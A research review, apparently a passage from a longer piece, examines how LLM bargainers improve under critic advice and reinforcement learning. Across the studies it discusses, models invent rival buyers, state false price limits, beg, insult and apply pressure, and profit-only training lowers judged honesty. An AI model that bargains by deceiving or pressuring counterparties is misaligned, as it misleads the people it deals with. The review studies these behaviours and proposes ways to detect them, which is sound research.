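The break-even rule can include the cost of failed negotiations. If each breakdown costs the seller $2 in wasted time, we add $2 to both brackets. The seller that went from $16 to $18 must then close at least 72% of its rounds, up from 67.5%. If breakdowns waste no time but another buyer has already offered $14, that offer replaces the $10 cost in the rule, and the seller can let its deal rate with the first buyer fall as low as 45%. A critic needs information about the player's breakdown costs and other offers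 before it can sensibly advise holding out for more.

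## Whether the gains come from firmer prices or from pressure

When a critic's advice raises a seller's price from $16 to $17, the price alone doesn't reveal what the seller learned. A critic can teach a player four things:

| What the critic teaches | How it raises a seller's price | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Firmer offers | The seller asks for more or concedes less | Coming down from $20 to $19 instead of $18 |
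| Honest argument | True facts support the price | Quoting the cost given in the instructions |
| False claims | Invented facts support the price | Quoting a cost that the seller made up |
| Pressure | Words make refusal seem costly | A deadline, a hint of leaving, a threat |

Some remarks fit more than one row. For example, inventing a rival buyer is a false claim that also creates pressure. Mentioning a real deadline creates pressure without a false claim.

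*Used Car Salesbots?* includes a negotiation over a loaf of bread that shows the difference between true and false claims. Claude Opus 4.7 played both sides. The buyer truthfully said it could get a loaf at the market for under $2.65, since its instructions let it buy one for $2.64 if the talks failed. The seller falsely said it couldn't go below $2.30, when its real limit was $1.32, and they settled on $2.30.

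### Leaving the table and threatening harm

A seller that walks away from a negotiation only withdraws its own offer. In the bread game, both sides then get a payoff of zero, because each can still trade on the open market at its reservation price. By contrast, carrying out a threat would leave the buyer worse off than if the two had never met.

This difference affects how much a seller can extract. Suppose the item is worth v to the buyer. Buying at price p gives the buyer v − p and no deal gives it zero, so it should accept any price up to v. If the seller credibly threatens harm worth h, refusing gives the buyer −h, so it should accept any price up to v + h. For example, a buyer that values the item at $20 and fears $5 worth of harm would pay up to $25.

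A sensible buyer with a $20 limit won't pay more than that just because the seller is willing to leave. If buyers start paying more than their limits after a critic's advice, a builder should therefore check the transcripts for threats. The cause could also be confusion, or false claims about quality that make the item seem worth more than it is.

A seller that is ready to leave is being firm, because it has in effect set a stricter stopping price. Telling the buyer that it is ready to leave adds some pressure, but is honest if the seller means it. A seller that calls $18 its lowest price and then accepts $16, for example, was bluffing.

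### What the critics advised

Fu and colleagues print ten suggestions from three critics, running on claude-instant, GPT-4 and Jurassic-2. They sort roughly like this:

| Suggestion | Type |
|---|---|
| Stress the high starting price, then offer slightly less | Firmer offers |
| Split a small remaining difference | A rule for offers, though it tells the player to concede |
| Be willing to walk away, and mention other interested buyers | Firmness, combined with a false claim that adds pressure |
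| Stress the balloon's special qualities (from two critics) | Argument, honest only if the qualities are real |
| Build rapport | Friendly persuasion, outside the four types |
| Ask what the buyer needs | Gathering information, also outside the four types |
| React to the offer with surprise | Mild pressure |
| Pause before answering | Mild pressure |
| Create a sense of urgency | Pressure |

The suggestion to walk away and mention other buyers is the hardest to classify. Walking away is sound advice for a seller with a price limit. But the game has only one buyer, so a seller that mentions others has to invent them. The critic may not have been recommending a lie, since the same advice would be fine for a seller who did have other buyers.

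None of the ten suggestions is a threat, which is mildly reassuring. But Fu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the list can't show how often critics recommend pressure or whether any critic recommended threats.

The players also made claims that no printed suggestion had asked for, such as that another store sold a similar balloon for $14, or that $15 wouldn't cover costs. So a builder who removes every dishonest suggestion before the player sees it will still have to check what the player says.

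Whether these claims were false depends on whether the prompts in Fu's repository supply a cost or a competing store. Those prompts are also worth checking for any instruction about honesty.

### A seller that only raises its target

Fu and colleagues didn't count tactics before and after advice. They measured language only by the length of replies in characters, which is a poor substitute. Li, Ng and colleagues coded eight tactics in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances (*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, 2025). Players who wrote more tended to use more of every tactic, from reasoning to compliments. A longer reply from a balloon seller could likewise contain more honest description, more invented detail or more pressure.

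The seller's promise to beat its previous price gives it a rising target, which could explain the balloon results even if the critic's suggestions had no effect.

Suppose each new buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $15 to $20. The seller ignores all advice and holds out for 50 cents more each round, from $16 in the first to $18 in the fifth. Its price rises by $2 and its deal rate falls from 80% to 40%, even though its wording stays the same. Fu and colleagues found the same general pattern of rising prices and falling deal rates.

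The same target could explain the similar gains from random human tips, if the sellers in that test made the same promise. The paper doesn't list the ten tips, so a reader can't tell whether they encouraged firmness or pressure.

The original transcripts could help show whether the target was responsible. Without a target, a seller that got $19 in one round would usually get less in the next, because part of its success was luck. A seller determined to beat $19 would mostly either sell for more or fail to sell. Fu's repository has a folder of experiments, and if it contains full transcripts, anyone could check this without running new negotiations.

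If the target explains most of the gain, the sellers improved mainly by conceding less on price. That would be less worrying than a gain from pressure, but it would also mean a one-line instruction could replace the critic.

### When a program sets the offers

*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* comes closer to separating offers from words. Its method, OG-Narrator, gives the buyer's pricing to a short program and leaves the language model to write the message. With a budget B and a limit of m turns, the buyer's offer at turn t is

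offer = (0.5 + 0.5 × t/m) × B.

A buyer with a budget of $100 therefore starts at about $50 and raises its offer up to $100. The program accepts as soon as the seller asks for no more than the current offer. In one example, the program sets an offer of $70 and the model only has to write a sentence asking for that price.

The tests used 930 Amazon products and a ChatGPT seller. The abstract reports that the deal rate rose from 26.67% to 88.88%, but these figures match a single model, Yi-34B, and use different denominators. Yi-34B made 248 deals across all 930 sessions without the program, and 799 deals in the 899 sessions that followed the required format with it. Counting only correctly formatted sessions both times, the rate still rose from 32.6% to 88.9%.

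According to the abstract, profits also rose tenfold. That figure can't be an ordinary ratio or be used to calculate a profit per deal, because every buyer lost money overall without the program. The buyers often paid more than their budgets, and most opened with offers of 80% to 100% of what they could spend.

Phi-2, a small model trained mainly for basic coding and never tuned for chat, made the largest total profit of the seven models tested with the program. It beat Llama-2-70B, which is about 26 times as large. A buyer evidently didn't need skilful language to get a good price from this seller, which often sold below its own cost.

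Firmer pricing doesn't explain the whole improvement. The program also kept buyers within budget and reduced formatting errors. Phi-2 completed 890 valid sessions with the program but only 47 without it. Some of the other models also took the seller's role by mistake when they ran without the program.

Oh and colleagues retested OG-Narrator in 2026 with less success. Its average deal rates ranged from 36.2% to 76.6% across the main comparisons and fell to 28.7% for single products when the buyers used their reasoning modes. They attribute the low rates to its rigid schedule. Patient sellers kept talking until the negotiation stalled, while impatient ones left early.

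The size of the surplus probably matters too. In the Amazon data, the seller's cost averaged about 64% of the buyer's budget, so a typical buyer's offers passed the seller's cost a little over a quarter of the way through the schedule. In the camera example from Oh and colleagues, the seller's cost is $400 and the buyer's budget is $500. The buyer starts at about $250 and doesn't reach $400 until 60% of the turns have passed, and an impatient seller may have left by then.

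These tests also contain a useful comparison that Oh and colleagues don't discuss. The pricing rule and the DeepSeek-v3.2 seller stayed the same while the model writing the buyer's messages changed. Dividing each average MERIT score by the deal rate gives the score per completed deal:

| Model writing the buyer's messages | Deal rate | MERIT per deal, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 2.76 |
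| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.1% | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.4% | 2.82 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.6% | 2.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9% | 2.00 |

Four of the five models got almost the same terms when they closed a deal, but their deal rates varied widely. The exception, gpt-oss-120b, closed only about 22 deals. The models' offers may have determined the price, while what else they said affected whether the seller stayed in the negotiation. But formatting errors could explain some of the differences in deal rate, especially for the two gpt-oss models.

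Without the schedule, GPT-5.1 closed nearly every deal but scored only 1.86 per deal. Its terms were therefore much better with the fixed offers, although the deals that still closed may also have been the easier ones.

### How far the opening price carries

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Salesforce, gives more evidence that numbers matter. In it, language models negotiated car purchases with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each model had private weights for the importance of each term. In 123 agreements over sedans, the final price closely followed the first price proposed but had little connection with the weight either side gave to price.

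This is a correlation, since Cosentino and colleagues didn't set the opening prices themselves. Varying production costs could explain the similar correlation that Bianchi and colleagues found, but they can't explain this one, because here the permitted price ranges for a sedan were the same in every trial.

Oh and colleagues did vary the opening price in their camera sales. Across the three buyers, each dollar off the opening price lowered the final price by 18 to 49 cents.

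A critic that persuades a seller to open higher could therefore raise prices without any pressure. The balloon game fixes the opening price, so its gains must come from something else. But the GPT-4 seller that called its $20 balloon "worth $25" showed the buyer a higher number without changing the offer, so even a test that controls the offers must account for numbers in the text.

Better information about the opponent didn't reliably help the Salesforce models. When the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The sellers understood the list but often used it to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return.

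Cosentino and colleagues then told both models to name something to give up and something to demand before making each offer. This made individual messages look more strategic but didn't make the agreements more efficient. A critic's advice could fail in the same way if the player repeats the right phrases but makes offers as weak as before.

### Do begging and lying pay?

Bianchi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to pretend to be desperate and to beg raised its payoff by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. In a sample message, a desperate buyer says its funds are very limited and asks for a price of 45. The buyer in this game normally has 100 units to spend and values the object at 60, so its claim about limited funds is false.

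The instruction came from the experimenters, not a critic. It also affected more than the wording. In its private reasoning, the desperate buyer planned to open below the asking price but not so low that the seller would leave. Bianchi and colleagues didn't hold the offers fixed, so the 20% could come partly from the begging and partly from different prices.

GPT-4 was also told to be cunning and insult its opponent. A cunning buyer ridiculed the seller's price and opened at 10. In a game about dividing $100, the insulting player won 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff stayed at about $49 because more games ended with nothing for either side. A critic that judged tactics by wins alone could therefore recommend insults that bring in no extra money.

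Oh and colleagues report that permission to deceive raised buyers' scores by about 0.10 and their deal rate by 10.62 percentage points. Most of the increase in the deal rate seems to come from including negotiations over several products, which the version without deception didn't have. Across the five buyers, single-product negotiations had an average deal rate of 78.4% without permission and 78.6% with it. The average score rose from 1.20 to 1.27, a small change given how much scores varied between runs. Sellers were also allowed to deceive, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

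Oh and colleagues print examples of buyers' private reasoning with and without their scoring formula, and in both cases buyers plan to hint at walking away. These are single examples, so they can't show whether the formula made such hints more common. They show that a buyer can calculate its likely gain carefully and still plan to apply pressure.

Models also mislead each other without a critic. *Used Car Salesbots?* tested five models with ordinary bargaining prompts. A GPT-5.2 judge that knew both sides' limits rated honesty from 0, for an outright lie, to 4, for being helpful even against the speaker's interest. When only one side knew both limits, that side scored between 1.01 and 1.26, below the 2 given for withholding information without misleading anyone.

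These models gained little by misleading the other side. Sellers who knew exactly how much the buyer could pay kept only 28% to 42% of the surplus. The researchers think the uninformed buyers' low opening bids lowered the price more than the sellers' claims raised it.

The paper also plots honesty against average gain and finds that the models differ in honesty but hardly at all in gain. This can't show whether lying helps a bargainer, because each model played against itself. The average of the buyer's and seller's gains therefore had to be half the deal rate, or about 0.5, however much either side lied.

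### Training a bargainer on profit

The main experiment in *Used Car Salesbots?* tests whether training for profit makes a model less honest. It trains the model's weights by reinforcement learning, with no critic and no written advice. The researchers tried a loop like the one Fu and colleagues used only in preliminary runs and found it too expensive to use at scale.

In each exchange, the buyer and seller each send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. The reward is the trained model's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal, and it includes no term for honesty.

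The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit each update to the weights. They normally ranked the 16 attempts at a scenario by reward and trained the model on the ranks, but for buyers they also tried the raw rewards. The table shows the changes when the trained side knew both limits and the other side knew only its own. A price change of 1 would equal the entire surplus.

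| Trained side | Algorithm | Reward | Change in price | Change in judged honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | Ranked | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | GRPO | Raw | −0.37 | −0.30 |
| Buyer | CISPO | Ranked | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Buyer | CISPO | Raw | −0.40 | −0.18 |
| Seller | GRPO | Ranked | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | Ranked | +0.47 | −0.72 |

Prices moved strongly in favour of the trained side, and its honesty score fell every time. When neither side knew the other's limit, the sellers' honesty scores fell even further, by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO.

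Results from the buyers trained with CISPO suggest that better prices don't require a matching loss of honesty. Raw rewards produced 87% of the price improvement that ranked rewards did, but only half the drop in honesty. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a firm bargainer that doesn't lie, but the comparison covers only two training setups and needs repeating.

The CISPO seller pushed so hard that its average deal price was slightly above the buyer's limit. The buyer's average gain fell from 0.631 of the surplus to −0.029, so it would have done better to refuse every deal. The seller also lost many deals, with its deal rate falling by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller. Its own gain rose by a reported 0.18, far less than the rise in price. (The reported changes in the two sides' gains don't add up to the change in the deal rate, as they should, so the exact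 size of the seller's gain is uncertain.)

Training one model to play both roles against itself favoured the seller, led to fewer deals and reduced the total gain in most conditions. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO.

In two example negotiations over a bag of salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. Before training, both models opened with bland remarks about finding a fair price, the seller asked for $5.50, and they settled on $5.84. After joint training, their opening remarks were almost the same, but the seller asked for $7.00 and the buyer eventually paid $6.50, 33 cents above its limit. The printed messages contain no invented rival, false deadline or threat.

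The judge rated the seller's honesty at 2 before training and 0 afterwards. The seller may have lied in the second exchange, which the paper doesn't print. But the judge could also see the offers, and may have considered it dishonest to ask for $7.00 while promising a fair price, so the honesty scores may partly reflect tougher offers. Having the judge rate the same messages with the prices removed would show how much the offers affect the scores.

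This suggests that profit training and a critic may change different things. Most of the critics' printed suggestions concern what to say, whereas in the salt example the trained model's prices changed a great deal and its wording barely changed. A reward based on price acts directly on the numbers, while a critic may tend to comment on wording because it reads the conversation.

### How to separate offers from words

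A builder can find out whether a particular player's gains come from firmer prices or from pressure by having one copy of the player choose the price at each turn and another write the message around it. The critic's advice can go in the prompt of either copy, both, or neither. Replaying old messages wouldn't work, because the opponent's replies will change and the messages will soon stop making sense.

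The table shows an imaginary game in which advice raises the seller's gain per round from 0.50 to 0.60. The last two columns give the results expected if only the offers matter and if only the words matter.

| Offers | Words | If only offers matter | If only words matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | Before advice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Before advice | Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 or less |
| Before advice | After advice | 0.50 | 0.60 |
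| After advice | Before advice | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After advice | Neutral | 0.60 | 0.50 or less |
| After advice | After advice | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Neutral messages would state only the offer, such as "My price is $17." The other messages should mention no price except the current offer, because saying the balloon is worth $25, for example, could introduce a new anchor. Real results will probably fall between the two columns, and the offers and words may work better together than separately.

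If the standard deviation of the deal price is $2, which is again a guess, a test with 500 rounds for each of the six combinations would detect a 35-cent difference between two of them about four times out of five. Those 3,000 rounds would cost about $720 at the prices Fu and colleagues paid for GPT-4 in 2023, plus the cost of the extra calls needed to write prices and messages separately.

If the words turn out to matter, the builder still has to find out which ones. One workable method comes from Li and colleagues, who had a language model mark which of eight tactics each message used and compared its labels with those of three experts on 128 messages. The model was more accurate when the prompt included definitions and examples, and it agreed with the experts more than crowd workers did. The eight tactics don't include threats, so a builder would have to add those, along with false claims,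 deadlines and hints of leaving. The builder should also hide from the labeling model which messages came after the critic's advice.

Another version of the test could keep the improved offers and delete every claim that the player's instructions don't support. If the gain remains, the builder can forbid those claims without losing it. Giving the seller a real second buyer in half of the rounds would also help. If the seller mentions rival buyers just as often in the other half, it has learned to invent them.

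## Whether the improvement carries over to other opponents and to trained models

In Fu and colleagues' game, the player always faces gpt-3.5-turbo, which keeps no memory of earlier rounds. A critic that reads a few of these rounds may find a generally sound rule, such as conceding in smaller steps, or one that relies on a quirk of this opponent. For example, if gpt-3.5-turbo usually gives in after a second refusal, advice to refuse twice would work very well against it but might be bad advice against other opponents.

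An opponent's quirks are also safer to exploit when it has no memory. If a buyer remembered that the seller had called $18 its "lowest price" last time and then dropped to $16, it would have good reason to hold out for $16 again.

A builder can measure how much of an improvement carries over by keeping the final prompt fixed and using it against an opponent the critic has never seen. The player also has to face that opponent without the advice, since some opponents are simply harder. The share of the improvement that carries over is

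(gain with advice − gain without advice, new opponent) / (gain with advice − gain without advice, old opponent).

Suppose advice raises a seller's gain per round from 0.50 to 0.60 against the old opponent and from 0.30 to 0.36 against the new one. The improvement is 0.10 against the old opponent and 0.06 against the new one, so 60% of it has carried over, even though the seller still gains much less against the new opponent. Fu and colleagues used only one opponent model, so this percentage can't be calculated from their results.

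### A planner that needs no practice rounds

Deng and colleagues objected that a critic loop has to start again for every new item. They instead trained a small model once and used it for every item. They chose RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that takes little compute to train. Before each of the buyer's messages, RoBERTa reads the conversation and picks one of 11 moves, such as proposing a counter-price, asking about the product or disagreeing with an offer, but it doesn't choose the price. A program turns the move into a one-sentence instruction, and gpt-3.5-turbo writes the message.

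The planner first learns to imitate the moves in 3,090 human negotiations. It then practises for 1,000 negotiations against a simulated seller, with a reward that depends on the final price. The reward is 0 if the buyer pays the seller's target price and 1 if it pays its own, and each exchange that doesn't finish the negotiation lowers the reward by 0.1. Another model determines whether the two sides have agreed and on what price.

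Deng and colleagues tested the planner on 188 new items and compared it with ICL-AIF and other methods. The last column is the average score divided by the deal rate.

| Buyer | Deal rate | Average score, failures as zero | Score per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 38.3% | 0.159 | 0.41 |
| ICL-AIF | 36.2% | 0.188 | 0.52 |
| Planner after imitation only | 66.5% | 0.228 | 0.34 |
| Planner after imitation and reward | 61.2% | 0.338 | 0.55 |

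Deng and colleagues call the improvement from ICL-AIF trivial and say that the method even reduced the deal rate. But the difference was only four deals, 68 instead of 72, which could easily be chance. When buyers advised by ICL-AIF did reach a deal, they also got almost as good terms as the fully trained planner. The planner's advantage comes almost entirely from closing more deals.

One example shows how written advice can fail. A buyer wants a mattress, listed at $150, for $135. ICL-AIF suggests offering cash, asking about flaws and asking about upcoming sales. The buyer asks about all three, and the seller says no each time, before offering $135. When the seller refuses, the buyer says thank you, and the two exchange goodbyes until time runs out. The planner instead has its buyer reject the seller's price several times, and the buyer gets the mattress for $137.50.

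The planner was tested on new items, but the simulated seller was the same model it had practised against. The planner's improvement therefore carries over to new items, which answers Deng and colleagues' objection, but it could still depend on how that model bargains.

### No strategy is best against every opponent

Liu and colleagues prove that no bargaining strategy is best against every possible opponent. The proof takes any strategy and constructs an opponent that defeats it. For a buyer that moves first, it works like this:

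1. Find the opening message that the buyer is least likely to send. If there are M possible messages, the chance of sending this one is at most 1/M.
2. Imagine a seller that treats the message as a password. If the buyer opens with it, the seller accepts any offer that covers its cost. Otherwise, the seller ends the negotiation.
3. A buyer that knew the password could send it with an offer equal to the seller's cost and take the whole surplus.
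4. The original buyer expects at most 1/M of the surplus, since it gets nothing unless it happens to send the password.

Players are unlikely to meet such a seller. The proof shows that no strategy is best against every opponent, but one could still do well against every opponent a player meets in practice.

In the accompanying experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote seven prompts for their bargainers, including the cunning and desperate ones that Bianchi and colleagues had found effective, and played them against each other. No prompt was consistently the best, so advice to act desperate, for example, may work only with certain opponents.

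Liu and colleagues also tested whether models improve just by remembering earlier rounds. Two Gemini 2.5 Flash models played each other for 20 rounds, with instructions to reflect on previous rounds and do better. In most of the 49 pairings of prompts, the player earned about as much in the last five rounds as in the first five.

The models may still have learned something, because the opponent also kept its history, and if both sides improve equally, the price stays the same. In the balloon game, only the player keeps its history, and some of its improvement may come from that advantage. A builder could test this by letting the opponent keep its old transcripts too.

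### Simulating the opponent before each message

Liu and colleagues' own method learns about each opponent during play. They based it on fictitious play, a 1951 procedure for simple repeated games. The player counts how often the opponent has made each move, assumes those rates will continue, and chooses the best response. With a little randomness added, the player's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it.

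Counting doesn't work for conversations because exact messages almost never repeat, so Liu and colleagues use language models to approximate it. On each of its turns, the player does the following:

1. It thinks of five different strategies and writes a message and an offer for each.
2. A separate model reads all the earlier rounds, summarises how the opponent behaves, and plays the opponent's part.
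3. The program plays out the rest of the negotiation after each of the five messages, with the player on one side and the imitation on the other.
4. The player sends the message that earned the most in simulation. After the real opponent replies, the process starts again.

When the imitating model can't confidently predict how the opponent would react, it is instructed to assume the outcome that suits the player best. This encourages the player to try untested demands. If the real opponent refuses, the refusal goes into the history and the next simulation can use it. Losing a deal to get that information is reasonable if many rounds remain, but not in the last round.

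Liu and colleagues also calculate a limit on the error that a poor imitation of the opponent can cause in the estimate of a strategy's expected reward. For each reply, they find the largest difference between the probabilities that the imitation and the real opponent give to any set of possible responses. The error, as a share of the surplus, is at most the sum of these differences. If four replies remain and the difference for each is at most 0.05, the estimate can be off by at most 0.20 of the surplus.

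In the main tests, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63, leaving a surplus of 20. Liu and colleagues chose these numbers because the game was harder for the models when the limits weren't multiples of five. A round lasted up to ten turns, and the results are averages over only ten runs.

The simulating player consistently beat opponents that adapted using Fu and colleagues' critic or either of two other methods. Liu and colleagues show this only in a chart, so the size of the lead is unclear.

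The method also raised a Gemini player's reward against other opponent models, by 4.9 to 6.9 points against Claude, 4.1 to 5.4 against Qwen and 5.2 to 5.6 against Llama, depending on the role. It still worked when the opponent's private limit changed every round, so the player wasn't just memorising that limit. However, only the way of learning about an opponent carries over, so the player still has to study each new one. Deng and colleagues' criticism of repeated practice applies to this method too.

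The simulations also require a lot of computation. With four candidate messages, a Gemini player used about 11 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as it did without the method. The reward rose by 4.3 points with two candidates, 12.1 with four and 12.7 with ten, so going beyond four added little. A version that required less computation had the player simulate both sides of the negotiation in a single response. For a Qwen buyer, this added only 2.6 points, compared with 10.0 for the full method.

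The five strategies also have to be different. When the player just generated five messages independently, the Qwen buyer gained 1.6 points. A critic could probably help by proposing five distinct strategies for the simulation to test, instead of giving the player three suggestions to follow.

### Imitation raised the share and rewards lowered it again

Fu and colleagues expected their findings from prompting to hold when training changes a model's weights. The closest tests train models on transcripts or rewards without a critic, so they can only show whether the same patterns appear.

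Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, first to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and then on a reward. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus per deal but reduced the deal rate in six of eight comparisons. Reward training largely reversed both changes. The table shows the approximate gain per round, which is the share per deal multiplied by the deal rate.

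| Player | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 8B buyer | o3-mini | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 8B seller | o3-mini | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 14B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 14B buyer | o3-mini | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
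| 14B seller | o3-mini | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

(Bergemann and colleagues' text gives the 8B buyer's untrained deal rate against GPT-4.1 as 53.5%, but their results table gives 70.0%, rising to 86.3% after imitation. The values above use the table, which fits their remark that reward training returned the rate to its original level. They therefore differ from the gains of 0.12 and 0.28 that follow from the text.)

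Imitation improved the gain per round in six of the eight comparisons, despite the lost deals. The improvement also carried over to two opponents that were not in the imitation data, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, with the 8B buyer gaining about 0.2 per round against each. The buyer also learned to bargain over cheap items. Against o3-mini, its share on the items with the lowest buyer limits rose from 1.8% to 31.5%.

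Deng and colleagues found the opposite pattern. After imitation, their planner closed more deals on worse terms, and training with the reward then improved the terms but led to slightly fewer deals. Whether imitation makes a bargainer firmer probably depends on whom it imitates. Their planner imitated ordinary people haggling, while DeepSeek-R1 produced its examples under a prompt that recommended bold opening offers and gradual concessions.

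### How the reward undid the gains

Bergemann and colleagues' full reward was

R = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + share of the surplus.

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The consistency score falls if, for example, the model accepts a worse offer than one it has already rejected. The share counts as zero if there is no deal or if the model accepts a price beyond its own limit.

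Bergemann and colleagues argue that this pushed the models toward closing deals, because a deal can earn something and walking away never does. That is true, but it can't be the whole explanation. The average of the last part of the reward is the gain per round, which already accounts for the trade-off between better terms and lost deals. The 8B buyer's gain per round fell from 0.35 to 0.14, which would not have happened if the model had successfully maximised it.

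The other three parts may have contributed. The training procedure compares eight attempts at the same negotiation and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Points that every attempt earns therefore make no difference, but a long negotiation has more chances to lose some. Here are two imaginary attempts by a buyer:

| | Format | Commands | Consistency | Share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
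| Accepts the seller's second offer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Haggles for ten messages, with one format error and one inconsistency | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.65 |

Training would favour the quick acceptance, though the harder bargainer earned more than twice as much of the surplus.

The training run may also have had a problem. Bergemann and colleagues write that the model learned to produce valid commands in the first 20 steps, and that its rate of accepting losing deals then fell from over 30% to under 5%. The high initial rate is strange because the models rarely accepted losing deals after imitation training. Starting the run from the original models would explain both that rate and why the final results are so close to those of the untrained models. But the paper describes the run as starting from the imitation-trained models, so this is only a guess.

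The reward more clearly increased losing deals, which it scored the same as sensibly walking away. When no profitable deal was possible, the 8B seller accepted a losing deal from o3-mini in 0.25% of negotiations after imitation training and 6.5% after reward training, an even larger rise than against GPT-4.1.

### A buyer trained on surplus

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes a similar experiment with a very different result. Its researchers trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters, another Qwen3 model, against a seller running on the same model. A deal at price P earned the buyer

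(budget − P) / |budget − seller's cost|,

limited to between −1 and 1. No deal earned zero, as in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment. But a deal above the budget earned a negative reward, and a formatting error or an offer above the budget ended the round with −1.

The buyer went through four stages in 60 training steps. It first learned to make much lower opening offers, and its share of the surplus rose. By about step 12 it was opening so low that sellers kept refusing, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. It then raised its opening offers a little, and the deal rate recovered. After step 30 it lowered them again, but the deal rate stayed at around 90%.

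The researchers attribute the improvement in the final stage to better persuasion. That may be part of the reason, but the buyer's offers also changed. In one example, the buyer has a budget of $56. Before training, it opens at $50 and soon offers the full $56. After training, it opens at $10, raises its offer to $25 and then $30, and gets the item at that price after falsely claiming that it can go no higher.

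The second stage resembles Fu and colleagues' results, where prices improved but fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The trained buyer got past this stage because failed rounds lowered its average reward. A critic that aims only for a better price has less reason to tell a player to demand less, and five rounds may be too few to show whether it would.

After training, the buyer's average reward on new products rose from 0.01 to 0.77. GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model, earned 0.40 as a buyer. The next table shows how the improvement carried over to GPT-5.4 as the seller, and to sellers prompted to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer.

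| Seller | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | Improvement | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.75 | |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.27 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 90% |
| Begging | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 94% |
| Insulting | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 87% |
| Unyielding | −0.37 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 64% |

Both the trained and untrained buyers earned much less from GPT-5.4 than from their usual seller, but most of the improvement from training remained. How much remained is uncertain because the paper gives 0.408 as both the average reward and the share per deal, which should differ because 25% of the negotiations failed. If 0.408 is the share per deal, the average reward was about 0.31 and 77% of the improvement carried over.

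The unyielding seller was the hardest opponent. The trained buyer's average reward against it was only 0.12, although GPT-5.4 earned about zero as the buyer. Some of the improvement over the untrained buyer, which averaged −0.37, has little to do with bargaining. Failing to reach a deal gives a reward of zero, so the untrained buyer's negative average must come from penalties, and the improvement came partly from learning to stay within its budget and format.

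This experiment also weakens Bergemann and colleagues' explanation, because the buyer's share of the surplus rose to 0.84 per deal even though walking away earned nothing here too. The penalties may explain the different result, but the model, the opponent and the starting point also differed.

### Several buyers at once

A critic loop with one opponent can't teach a seller to look for a better buyer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller to do this in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*. The seller negotiates with several buyers in separate conversations. Each buyer has a private budget and makes an opening offer. The seller has too few messages to bargain fully with everyone, so it has to decide which buyers deserve more attention.

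General-purpose models tended to focus on the buyer who had made the highest offer so far. The researchers rewarded their seller for its profit on the deal and penalised it for offering or accepting a price below its cost. The seller learned to open high and test what different buyers could pay. It earned substantially more than leading general models, both by bargaining better and by selling to buyers with larger budgets. It still did well with unfamiliar buyer styles and budgets.

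A higher price therefore doesn't have to mean the seller bargained harder. Suppose an item cost the seller $30, and one buyer has a budget of $60 while another has $120. A seller that gets $55 from the poorer buyer takes $25 of a $30 surplus, or 83%. A seller that finds the richer buyer and settles for $85 takes $55 of a $90 surplus, or 61%. The second seller earns more than twice the profit with a smaller share of the surplus. With several buyers, it makes more sense to divide the seller's profit by the largest surplus available from any of them, which gives 28% for the first seller and 61% for the second.

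### What still holds after training

Bold opening offers carry over better than the other tactics, though the balloon game's script ruled them out. The 30B buyer and the multi-buyer seller learned them from rewards, and Bergemann and colleagues' models learned them by imitation.

The trade-off between price and deal rate also appears in training, but it isn't always permanent. The 14B seller lost about half of its deals after imitation and ended up worse off. The 30B buyer's deal rate fell for a while and then recovered, and the buyer kept its better prices. Whether a player recovers probably depends on whether failed rounds count against it.

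Fu and colleagues' finding that weaker models improve less does not hold here. The 8B buyer, which had the lowest gains before training, more than doubled its gains through imitation, and the 30B buyer's gains rose from almost nothing to well above GPT-5.4's. Since both were buyers, Fu and colleagues' difficulty in improving weak buyers seems to come from the method or the game rather than the role.

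Whether a model learns to refuse bad deals depends on the reward used in training. The 30B buyer, which lost points for exceeding its budget, did so in 10.35% of test negotiations before training and 0.10% afterwards. The 8B seller received no extra penalty for selling below cost and became worse at refusing bad deals. A reward based only on profit likewise does nothing to preserve honesty.

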